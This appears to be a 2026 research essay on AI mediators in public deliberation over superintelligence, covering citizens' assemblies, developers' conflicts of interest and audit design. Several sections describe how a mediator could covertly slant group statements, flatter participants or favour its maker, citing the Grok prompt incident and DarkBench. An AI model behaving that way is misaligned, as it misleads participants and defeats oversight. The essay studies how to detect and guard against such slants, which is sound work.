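- It could ask for each person's estimate before showing them anyone else's. In Google DeepMind's charity experiment, numbers that the facilitator repeated may have become anchors, and a widely quoted 10% could do the same.
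- It could ask what evidence would change the estimate. If Ana and Ben would both trust the same safety test, they have something useful to recommend together.
- It could draft conditional statements, such as "If the chance of extinction is above 2%, no company should build superintelligence."

Ana, Ben and Dev could all support the last statement. Only Chloe would object, and the text could record her reason. The group would then agree on a rule by three to one, although it is evenly split on what to do today. Three of the four would want to wait if everyone later came to believe that the risk was 10%, and three would want to build if everyone came to believe it was 0.1%.

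The mediator should publish the range of the four estimates, from 0.1% to 10%, which is more honest than averaging them. The ordinary average is about 5%, which is above Ana and Ben's limit, so the group would wait. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 1%, so the group would build. The choice of formula would decide the result, and almost nobody would notice.

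This approach has limits. No test can measure the risk of extinction the way engineers measure the load on a bridge, so even the conditional statement depends on someone judging whether its condition holds. Many people also find it hard to say whether they would accept a risk of 0.01%, and may do better with "one in 10,000" and a comparison with familiar risks. Some would choose their estimate to suit the policy they already wanted, though asking about the probability before the policy would help a little.

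### A citizens' assembly to watch the race

On 23 September, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They were responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower development eleven days earlier. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly backed Amodei.

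Landemore and Tang think AI companies can't slow down just by agreeing to. They describe a race between companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by arguing that China would win if they slowed down, which is the best excuse for continuing the domestic race.

Landemore and Tang believe that such a race is closer to a "stag hunt", a story from Rousseau, than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others. Here the stag is a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare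 is a temporary lead.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 6 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. If six companies with the same payoffs all had to hold back, and each decided independently, each would need to be just over 90% sure of each of the other five. Nobody has to force the players to cooperate, but each needs strong assurance that the others will.

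Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which would supply some of the verification. But the companies would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival company has little reason to trust the arrangement, and a rival government has even less. This is the main reason for making the assembly independent of companies and governments.

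An assembly of ordinary people would depend on technical evaluators for evidence, because it couldn't inspect a data centre itself. But it could decide what evidence is good enough, question the evaluators in public and announce whether the companies had kept their commitments. People chosen by lottery from many countries would be harder to dismiss as agents of the US or Chinese government than a panel appointed by either.

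The argument works only if the race is a stag hunt. Suppose a country that raced while its rival held back would gain 12 instead of 6. It would then do better by racing whatever the rival did, and a reliable witness would only assure it that the rival was holding back. Landemore and Tang reject this possibility because a lead in unsafe AI could ruin the leader as well. Whether that risk changes the choice depends on how likely ruin seems. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, a 10% risk lowers the value of leading from 12 to 2, and a shared slowdown is much better. A 0.1% risk lowers it only to 11.9, and racing is still better. Two governments with the same interests could therefore disagree about whether the race is a stag hunt because they believe different experts.

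In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang considers translation safe and wants it to keep accelerating, but says computing power meant for systems that we understand less well than rockets should go to safer uses. An assembly would therefore need a more precise question than "Should AI slow down?", and someone would have to decide which systems are too poorly understood to accelerate.

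Landemore (2023), with Tang and Andrew Sorota, called for global, democratic governance of AI that would include randomly selected citizens. In 2024 Landemore urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global citizens' assembly, which its supporters hoped to launch at a UN summit that September. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that such an assembly was being set up but would initially focus on climate.

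### What AI tools would do in a global process

Landemore had set out a role for AI tools in August 2026, in a separate proposal of her own. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests a process in three stages that would produce a kind of constitution for AI:

1. AI companies' chatbots ask people around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Language models turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region.
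2. People from many countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators. They test the models' reasons and replace the ones they reject.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies take up the main issues, with referendums where possible. A global assembly then confirms, changes or replaces the earlier drafts.

If there isn't time to finish, the world will at least have the first draft. Landemore defends starting with the companies because nobody else can reach as many people. OpenAI reported more than a billion monthly users in June.

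A large number of answers doesn't make the sample representative. A billion people is about one in eight of the world's population. If 60% of them wanted companies to build superintelligence but only 40% of everyone else did, true support would be 42.5%, and the consultation would report 60% however many users answered. People who avoid chatbots because they distrust AI would be missing. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them without starting again. But later generations might not be able to correct a decision to build superintelligence.

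She also warns that the models aren't neutral, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or more individualist than those of any society in the survey. She suggests having several models work on the draft together, so that others can check a record of their disagreements. This would help with errors that only one model makes, but less with a bias they all share, and the models would still belong to a few companies.

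The August and September proposals are hard to combine on this point, because an assembly that used those companies' models for translations and summaries would depend on the same companies whose pace it was supposed to judge. Volunteers and professional translators could do some of this work, but they would make a global discussion slower and much more expensive.

### Authority, speed and enforcement

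No law gives a global assembly power over a company in California or Hangzhou. Its makeup would also look strange to the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most. If an assembly had 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 40 would be American and 170 Chinese. The two countries have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity but would have only about a fifth of the seats. Giving them more would make their cooperation more likely but weaken the assembly's claim to speak equally for everyone.

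Dossier objects on sovereignty grounds to the international slowdown that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had requested. It warns that Americans would hand power to an international committee, presumably made up of the signatories themselves. Choosing an assembly by lottery would answer the second complaint, since few members would work in AI, but not the first. An American who never agreed to be bound by the assembly could reasonably ask why its vote should count against her own government's decision.

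One alternative would rely on the authority of an existing government. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, randomly selected for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen.

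This council would have power from the first day, because few companies would want to give up those contracts. But it would only decide how models behave, and a company could follow its chosen constitution and still build superintelligence. It also couldn't bind China. The government's AI testing centre would compile and vet much of the briefing material, so members would depend on an agency that answers to the president.

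Speed is a problem for every version. Landemore would prefer an in-person process over several years, but proposed the online one because there may not be enough time. If Christiano's warning of six to 12 months is right, Frazier's three-month briefing would take up much of the remaining time. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation may be an intentional way "to slow things down just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and safe, but this works only if AI companies stop development while the assembly meets.

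Assemblies are slow, so they are better suited to decisions that can be made before or after an emergency. An assembly could decide in advance how much risk justifies a pause and what powers officials may use in an emergency, and later judge whether officials had stayed within those limits. These are mostly questions of values, which go out of date more slowly than technical evidence. An assembly could not diagnose an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

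Enforcement currently looks like the hardest of the three. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) describes how governments responded to Amodei: White House adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". In November, according to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If an assembly asked these governments to act, they probably wouldn't.

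Landemore doesn't expect her constitution to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades although no court enforces it. She admits that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to agreements on chips and computing power. That might worry a small country, but it is a weak threat against the United States, which already has most of the computing power.

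Tang's own example suggests that stronger rules are needed. In Tang's account, companies changed their refrigerants to protect the ozone layer only once the Montreal Protocol had set an end date for the old ones. Governments negotiated that treaty. Dossier objects that such an agreement on AI would be impossible to verify in China, because AI development doesn't emit gases that satellites can detect. This is probably too pessimistic, since the largest training runs need huge data centres that use a lot of electricity. But inspectors would still have to find out what the computers were doing, and a citizens' assembly couldn't give them access to the data centres.

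### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI is a more modest campaign to connect the public to international decisions. Its supporters are about 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI. The executive summary of the Citizens' Track report, reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people affected help to shape it. The campaign wants to link community discussions to global meetings so that local groups can influence negotiators and press for the results afterwards.

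The campaign launched its report in July 2026, around events in Geneva. At the end of the month it published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. By the end of November, neither the campaign nor Landemore and Tang appear to have convened an assembly on superintelligence.

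The toolkit could make one much cheaper to organise. Two years earlier, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had described several designs for global deliberation. In one, partners in many places hold local dialogues within a common framework, and a global report combines the results. Another involves paying existing assemblies to discuss AI. A standing climate assembly, for example, might consider AI's environmental effects.

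Local dialogues let people meet in person and speak their own language, which a global online discussion can't easily offer. But if each organiser writes the question and chooses the speakers, nobody can tell whether people in Nairobi and Glasgow disagree about superintelligence or were asked different things. The toolkit could leave most of the agenda open but require a few identical questions, asked before and after the discussion. Two should cover how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept.

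## What changes when the mediator's developer has a stake in the answer?

A government that wanted an AI mediator for a national deliberation on superintelligence would probably have to get the language model from a company that hopes to build superintelligence. Such a company is an interested developer, which means that it supplies the mediator and gains or loses by what the public decides. The case for distrusting its mediator has four steps:

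1. The developer gains if the public gives it permission to build.
2. The developer controls the mediator's training, instructions and updates.
3. Outsiders can't easily see a small slant.
4. Participants' trust in the mediator is therefore weak evidence that it is neutral.

This argument applies even if the developer is honest. Even honest judges don't normally hear cases about companies they own shares in, because nobody could tell from the ruling whether the shares had influenced it.

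### Testing the argument

The developer does have a stake in the answer, but it can sometimes gain from slower development. A company that leads the field might welcome a licensing law that smaller rivals couldn't afford to obey, or a pause that preserved its lead. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed slower development in September 2026. Anyone checking a mediator for slant would therefore need to know which policy its developer wanted at the time.

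The temptation to slant the mediator also depends on how much power the deliberation has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that permission to build is worth $100 billion to a company, and a slanted mediator would raise the chance of getting it by one percentage point. The slant is then worth $1 billion. If exposure would cost the company $10 billion, slanting pays as long as the chance of getting caught is below 10%. When the result has no legal force, a slant gains the company almost nothing, so good conduct in a non-binding consultation is a poor guide to conduct in a binding one.

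A developer can have full or partial control of the mediator. A company that trains a model and runs it on its own computers has full control. If a ministry writes the instructions, the company still decides how the model was trained and when to replace it. Frazier argues that a small number of private actors hold the power to shape models' values, and that they wrote the documents setting out those values without formal democratic oversight. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* similarly describes a small number of developers setting most of these values, with little opportunity for public input. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and deploy a mediator.

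The best-supported step is that a small slant is hard to see, because even an auditor could easily miss shifts like those in the charity experiment. But the developer can run the mediator on thousands of simulated groups overnight, change one sentence in the instructions and run it again, so it could know about a slant that nobody else can measure.

The value of participants' trust depends on how differently they would react to a slanted mediator. Suppose a group would call a neutral mediator fair 90% of the time and a slightly slanted one fair 80% of the time. An outsider starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that the mediator is slanted, then hears that the group called it fair. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a slant is now:

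(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.18

The group's approval lowers the outsider's estimate of the probability that the mediator is slanted from 20% to 18%. A complaint would be more informative, because it would raise the estimate to 33%. Surveying many more groups is of limited help, since nobody knows in advance whether a neutral mediator on this subject would get approval from 90% or 80% of groups. The difference in approval between a neutral and a slanted mediator could also be small, since few people in Jakesch and colleagues' writing experiment noticed the AI's slant.

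The argument holds up fairly well as a reason for outsiders to withhold trust until they have better evidence, but it is not evidence that any mediator is slanted.

### What one changed instruction can do

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, its standing instructions on the social network X, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change broke its internal policies, and promised to publish the prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

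One edit to Grok's instructions changed its political output for users across the platform without any retraining. This is good evidence that whoever can edit a mediator's instructions can influence every group that uses it. But Grok wasn't mediating anything, and xAI blamed the edit on a breach of company rules, not a company decision. People also noticed the change quickly because the replies were obviously off topic, whereas an instruction such as "describe the benefits before the risks" would produce nothing that looked odd.

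Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and treats it as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. Anthropic argues that publishing it lets people tell which of the model's behaviours are intended. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and describes it as a public reference that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach.

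These documents make deliberate slanting riskier, because an employee who knew about it could point to a broken public promise. But they don't let an outsider see whether the company has kept the promise. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic also gives its model supplementary instructions on sensitive issues such as medical advice and cybersecurity requests. That is reasonable for those subjects, but it means that a reader of the constitution can't assume they have seen all the instructions the model receives.

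Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a developer deliberately steered a public deliberation. This is only mildly reassuring, because a small slant can be hard to detect and companies have had relatively little to gain from the exercises held so far.

### Do models favour their makers?

A model could favour its maker without being told to. Its training data may include the company's announcements, and the employees who judge its answers may share the company's outlook.

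There is some evidence that chatbots can favour their developers' products. Researchers found that some did when tested with DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts published in 2025 that includes questions designed to reveal brand bias. But recommending the developer's chatbot over a rival's is very different from slanting a group statement about whether to license AI companies, and a model could easily do one without the other.

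Researchers could test for policy bias by asking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to summarise the same 100 public submissions, some demanding that OpenAI stop its research and others, identical except for the company name, demanding that Anthropic stop. If each model gave less space to demands aimed at its own maker, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. But the test would miss the bias that matters most here. All the leading companies would lose from a ban on superintelligence, so their models might equally play down calls for every company to stop, and comparing them would show no difference. Researchers would need summaries from people with no stake in the industry as a baseline.

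Models' political leanings are better documented than their leanings towards their developers. In an experiment described below, Anthropic trained one model on principles from the public and another on its own principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that both models gave survey answers closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservative ones. The difference was small but statistically significant. This unintended slant appeared with both sets of principles, so it probably came from something the models shared, such as the text they first learned from.

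### The questions companies have asked

A company can also influence the outcome by choosing the question, which takes no slant in the mediator at all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all asked the public about AI or other products of their own:

| Exercise | Who chose the question | Could the answer be "don't build it"? | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | OpenAI supplied a list, and teams could add their own | Outside the programme's scope | Set up a team to continue the work |
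| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) | The organisers | No, participants wrote rules for a chatbot | Trained an experimental model and later adopted one principle |
| Meta, Community Forums (from 2022) | Meta, working with Stanford | The subjects assumed that the products would exist | Unclear |
| OpenAI, collective alignment (2025) | OpenAI | No, participants ranked a chatbot's answers | Revised parts of its Model Spec |

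OpenAI's first programme, announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI should follow. OpenAI described them as a step towards democratic processes for overseeing "AGI and, ultimately, superintelligence". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of work.) The questions OpenAI listed were much narrower, such as when a chatbot should give medical advice and whether pictures of "a CEO" should show a diverse range of people.

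OpenAI limited the programme to model behaviour so that it could test the recommendations by comparing model versions. It also encouraged questions that couldn't be answered with yes or no. These rules are sensible for a pilot, but they leave little room for the question "Should anyone build superintelligence?" The results weren't binding, "at least for now".

Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants on democratic inputs to AI, and ten won. When the winners had finished, OpenAI released their code and announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), described plans but no changes that OpenAI had already made to a model.

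OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a second exercise that grew out of that work. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four AI-written answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

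The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, two unrelated rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI also admits that the model had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect those learned preferences rather than what the Spec requires. OpenAI's model was in effect assessing OpenAI's own rules, and the company had a stake in the result, although it was open about the problem and published the data.

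Where people disagreed with the model, researchers and an automated system proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others as wrong in principle or infeasible. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy and product changes already under way, and were least likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. The participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI says it is concerned about the legitimacy of such a heavily automated process.

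### How a rule about relevance can remove an answer

Anthropic's experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project shows most clearly how an answer can disappear without anyone intending to suppress it. The organisers invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, their academic paper on the experiment, explain how the votes became training material:

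1. The organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles.
2. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. The researchers ranked these by group-informed consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
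5. They merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction to "choose the response that" best fitted the idea.

The cut-off in the fourth step was a consensus score of 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement in each. The researchers chose the cut-off for a technical reason, as they thought training was more likely to work if the public constitution was about as long as Anthropic's. The length of Anthropic's document therefore determined how much agreement a public statement needed.

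The moderation rule matters more for superintelligence. The moderators removed statements that Anthropic couldn't turn into training principles, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." By the same rule, "Anthropic should not build this chatbot" would have counted as irrelevant, because it can't be carried out by choosing one response over another. "AI should not give advice" reached the voters, who rejected it. The moderators worked for the Collective Intelligence Project, not Anthropic, but an independent moderator who applies a company's definition of relevance will still remove whatever falls outside it.

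Because the organisers published the data, anyone can search the statements to see whether a participant asked the company to stop. The recruitment makes such a request less likely than it would be among the general public. Participants had to have discussed generative AI and read news about it in recent months, because pilot participants who hadn't were often confused. The sample matched the country in age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had paid no attention to AI or had been avoiding the subject.

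Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution did as well as the other in tests of language and mathematics and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. The experiment didn't itself change any product, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Members of the public had therefore brought about a real change, but a small one, since about half of the ideas in their constitution had no equivalent in Anthropic's.

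It is much less clear what Meta did with the results of its forums. Lazar and Manuali describe its forum on virtual reality as a way to devise rules on bullying and harassment, but this doesn't show which rules Meta later changed. A later forum dealt with how AI chatbots should behave. Participants could help decide how Meta should run virtual worlds and chatbots, but both topics presupposed that Meta would offer them.

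Lazar and Manuali note that some critics dismiss such projects as "democracy-washing", using public participation to make a company look accountable when it isn't. OpenAI itself had listed "participation washing" among the dangers its grant applicants should avoid. But companies have good reason to ask narrow questions, because they can act on an answer about how their chatbots behave, whereas governments should decide whether anyone may build superintelligence. OpenAI described its programme as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it. The criticism becomes fair when a company cites these exercises as evidence that the public has a say over AI in general, since people who help decide how a chatbot behaves haven't thereby consented to superintelligence.

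### Influence through funding

AI companies also support much of the research on AI and deliberation, including work that bears on whether their own tools are fair. The generative social choice project was one of OpenAI's ten grant winners. Anthropic employees helped test language models on Polis data. Saffron Huang worked on the constitution experiment for the Collective Intelligence Project, which she co-founded. By 2025 she was also a researcher at Anthropic, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*. The Collective Intelligence Project also partnered with OpenAI.

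These researchers have shown some independence from the companies. OpenAI thanked Hélène Landemore in its announcements of both the grants and their results, and she has since called for a citizens' assembly on AI that is independent of AI companies. The generative social choice team worked on guaranteeing a place for minority views, which does not help a company that wants an easy consensus.

The developer's stake more plausibly affects which problems get attention. A grant programme about model behaviour will produce better ways of asking about model behaviour. Few other organisations can offer $1 million for research on deliberation along with access to the engineers who train the models, so methods that suit companies' questions will tend to mature first. When a government eventually wants to ask whether anyone should build superintelligence, the available tools may have been designed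 to collect rules for chatbots.

### The case for letting developers build mediators

Developers have skills that are hard to find elsewhere. The team behind the constitution experiment wasn't sure it could have trained its models without working very closely with the people at Anthropic who invented the method. A university or ministry that built a mediator on its own might end up with a worse one, and errors in interpreting what people say can distort the result as badly as bias toward the developer.

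The companies have also been fairly open. Google DeepMind published the questions and data from the Habermas Machine trials. Anthropic explained its judgment calls at length, including one it considered a probable mistake, which was to use the same training prompts for both constitutions. OpenAI reported several findings that cast doubt on its own methods:

- Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that such people were more enthusiastic about how models behaved.
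- Many teams found that public views changed frequently, even from day to day.
- Some participants were nervous about using AI to write policy.
- Participants in two of the projects were cautious about how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

The first of these is especially awkward for the companies, because they recruited their own participants in much the same way. Publishing it counts in OpenAI's favour, but admitting that a research method has flaws does a company very little harm. A harder test would be publishing a finding that threatened the business, such as a representative group turning against superintelligence after a month of study. No company-run exercise has asked a question that could produce such a finding.

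Other sponsors also have a stake in the answer, including campaigners for a ban, such as the Future of Life Institute, and governments that want people to adopt AI. If a campaign for a ban wrote a mediator's instructions, all four steps of the argument would apply to the campaign, with "ban" in place of "permission".

A company's mediator is still harder to check and challenge than a campaign's poll. Everyone can read the wording of a poll, and a critic who dislikes it can pay for another one with different wording, as the AI Policy Institute's results on bans and safety standards showed. A slant in a language model is much harder to detect, and very few organisations could build a rival model of the same quality.

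### Tendencies that nobody chose

A mediator might not be neutral even if its developer had no stake in the answer, because training often produces behaviour that nobody intended. An early version of the models in the constitution experiment responded to the message "hey" with "I apologize, upon further reflection my previous responses were inappropriate and harmful". This happened because the training data contained too many examples about avoiding harm, and the researchers fixed it by rebalancing the data.

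Other side effects are harder to spot. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, and the model trained on it was more willing to answer some questions and less willing to answer others. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific evidence, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. But the public's model declined political opinion questions more often. Huang and colleagues think both changes came from the same principles, because the model treated the moon landing as a matter of evidence and politics as a matter of opinion.

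A mediator with this tendency would have to treat claims about superintelligence as either questions of fact or matters of opinion. If it treated "people could control superintelligence" as a factual question, it might tell a group what it took to be the expert view. If it treated the claim as an opinion, it might leave out evidence the members needed. Either choice could affect the result, and the mediator would make it instead of the people who asked for objectivity.

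Flattery is a more familiar example. In the discussion published by The UnPopulist, Clay Shirky of New York University traces it to a common training method in which people repeatedly choose between two answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learned to agree. Shirky expects AI for groups to come next, and warns that technology companies regularly design tools for individuals and underestimate what happens when groups use them.

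The Habermas Machine learned from participants' ratings and rankings, so it could in principle develop a similar tendency. Participants may give better ratings to a reassurance that everyone's concerns are important than to a plain account of who disagrees with whom. Tessler and colleagues raise a related problem with very large groups, where people who can no longer check whether a text reflects 1,000 opinions are more likely to reward a model for output that only looks right. If participants prefer calm statements about superintelligence to alarming ones, a model might learn to write calm ones even when an alarming one would be closer to what participants wrote.

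A model might also have acquired tendencies about AI itself, which would matter here because the group would be deciding whether companies should build more powerful successors to the model summarising its views. This is speculative, but researchers could test for it by giving a mediator matching sets of opinions about pausing superintelligence and about pausing another technology, such as a new kind of nuclear reactor. If the mediator's statements were consistently softer on one topic than the other, that difference would be worth explaining.

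Accidental slants are more worrying when the developer has a stake in the answer, because it has less reason to correct the ones that suit it. Suppose training produces 20 small slants, ten that favour building superintelligence and ten that favour stopping. The company's engineers thoroughly investigate complaints about the slants towards stopping and fix nine. The slants towards building seem less urgent, so they fix only five. The finished mediator has five slants towards building and one towards stopping, although nobody put them there deliberately and every correction made the system fairer.

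## What safeguards would let outsiders trust the result?

An AI mediator can end up favouring its developer even if every engineer acted honestly, so a company's good intentions give outsiders little reason to trust the result. Outsiders need a process that would probably expose a slant, and that limits the damage if nobody finds it.

### An independent sponsor

The sponsor chooses the question, the tool and what happens to the result, so a company that wants to build superintelligence shouldn't be the sponsor. A parliament or a foundation with no money in AI could sponsor the exercise instead. Either could ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, a question the companies never included in their own exercises.

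An independent sponsor may still have a preferred answer. A ministry that wants AI investment could hold five small deliberations and publish only the one it liked. If each had an even chance of supporting the construction of superintelligence, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would. The ministry can rule this out by announcing beforehand what it will ask, how many deliberations it will hold and when it will publish the results. Even then, it would probably have to rent its model from an AI company, which may also have a preferred answer.

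### Who trains the model and who runs it

At the end of their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues ask, "Who should be responsible for training and deploying the system?" They leave that question open, along with how to protect a mediator from tampering and how to keep participants' opinions private.

One safeguard is to divide the work. A company or university could train the model, a public body could run it on its own computers, and a third organisation could audit it. This is easiest with an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. The public body can keep the same version throughout the deliberation, and critics can run that version on the same opinions to see whether they get similar statements.

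Governments could also pay for their own models. The OECD's *What can governments do?* mentions Poro, a language model that runs on the EU supercomputer LUMI. A public model would have no shareholders, though it might interpret people's opinions less well than a company's best model.

Model versions can be hard to track, even when a public record lists them. DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the UK's science and technology ministry, describes a tool that analyses consultation responses. It lists the model as GPT-4o and the version as "2024-02-01 - API Version". That date identifies the interface through which the tool reaches the model, and it precedes GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Readers therefore can't tell from the record which version of the model the ministry tested.

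The UK's Department for Transport built a similar tool with Google's Gemini models, and had to rewrite and re-test the tool's instructions whenever it changed models. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) also explains that the output varies from run to run, so the team averaged some test results over five runs. If a critic reruns a mediator once and gets a different statement, that doesn't prove that anyone changed it.

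Publishing the AI mediator's instructions lets outsiders check for slanted lines such as "describe the benefits before the risks", but it also helps participants who want to game the mediator. A sponsor could solve this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the instructions before the deliberation and the full text afterwards. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it would no longer match the instructions if someone changed a single character. But a slant from training wouldn't appear in the instructions, and nobody can find it by reading the model's billions of parameters.

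### Briefing material from both sides

Participants can only weigh the arguments they have heard. Tessler and colleagues point out that deliberative polls provide balanced briefings and that Ireland's Citizens' Assembly heard from a wide range of experts. They suggest that an AI system could answer participants' questions from information that people had already checked for balance.

A company that wants to build superintelligence and a campaign that wants to ban it could each write a section of the briefing. The sections would have the same length and number of claims, and each side would mark the claims it disputed in the other's. The two sides might still leave out a third view. If both assume that superintelligence is close, neither has much reason to include a scientist who thinks it is decades away. Either side could also stall by refusing to approve the text, so the organisers would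 need a deadline after which they publish both sections with the objections attached.

Weinberg welcomes software that adjusts the complexity of an explanation to a participant's background, but warns that people who receive different material may end up working from different facts. Organisers could let the software simplify the wording of the briefing as long as everybody gets the same claims.

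### Mediators from different developers

Using several mediators can expose a slant that only one of them has, but it helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three models each misread 10% of comments, a majority vote gets 2.8% wrong when their errors are independent and 10% wrong when they all misread the same comments.

The Department for Transport's tool analyses each response several times and assigns a theme only if most of the runs agree. This improved its accuracy, but all the runs use one developer's family of models. A majority vote can correct a random error in one run, but not a bias that all the runs share. Models from different companies would be a better check, though they may share some biases too.

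### How large an audit needs to be

To compare two mediators, an auditor could randomly assign groups to one or the other, then ask every member to rate their support for allowing superintelligence from 0 to 100 and average the ratings within each group. Because the assignment is random, any difference in these averages between the two sets of groups comes from either the mediator or chance.

Some groups will be much more supportive than others whatever the mediator does. Suppose their averages have a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of groups are within 20 points of the overall average. The number of groups the auditor needs for each mediator is:

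n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical mediators would appear to differ in one audit out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

| Difference to detect | Groups per mediator | People in total (groups of five) | Payments for one hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
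| 5 points | about 250 | 2,500 | $30,000–$37,500 |
| 2 points | about 1,570 | 15,700 | $188,000–$236,000 |
| 1 point | about 6,270 | 62,700 | $752,000–$941,000 |

The payment estimates use a rate of $12 to $15 an hour, which Zaghouani gives for recruiting people through an online platform. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many groups.

An auditor who could afford only 250 groups per mediator would have about a 20% chance of detecting a two-point slant. The other 80% of the time, the auditor would report "no significant difference" and the sponsor might announce that the mediators had passed. The margin of error is more informative. It would be about 3.5 points either way, so even a measured difference of zero wouldn't rule out a two-point slant, which could decide a close vote.

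About $200,000 is a lot for a research team but very little for a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence. A one-hour audit could miss a slant that builds up over several weeks, but if participants deliberated for 30 hours instead, payments for the two-point audit would rise to between $5.7 million and $7.1 million.

An auditor can get more from a small budget by measuring support before the session as well as after it. If groups' averages before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the five-point audit needs only about 90 groups per mediator and the two-point audit about 565. The auditor can also give both mediators the same written opinions and have independent readers compare the drafts. This removes the differences between groups, but it tests only what the mediators write, not how people respond.

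An audit can easily be too small if its planners count people instead of groups, because members of a group influence each other and their answers aren't independent. Zaghouani proposes a study with 150 people in each of five conditions, at a total cost of $11,000 to $15,000. In groups of five, the 150 people in each condition would make only 30 groups, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points on the scale used here. Zaghouani planned the study mainly to compare how strongly people endorse statements, and it would be a poor test for a small slant.

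### A comparison group without AI

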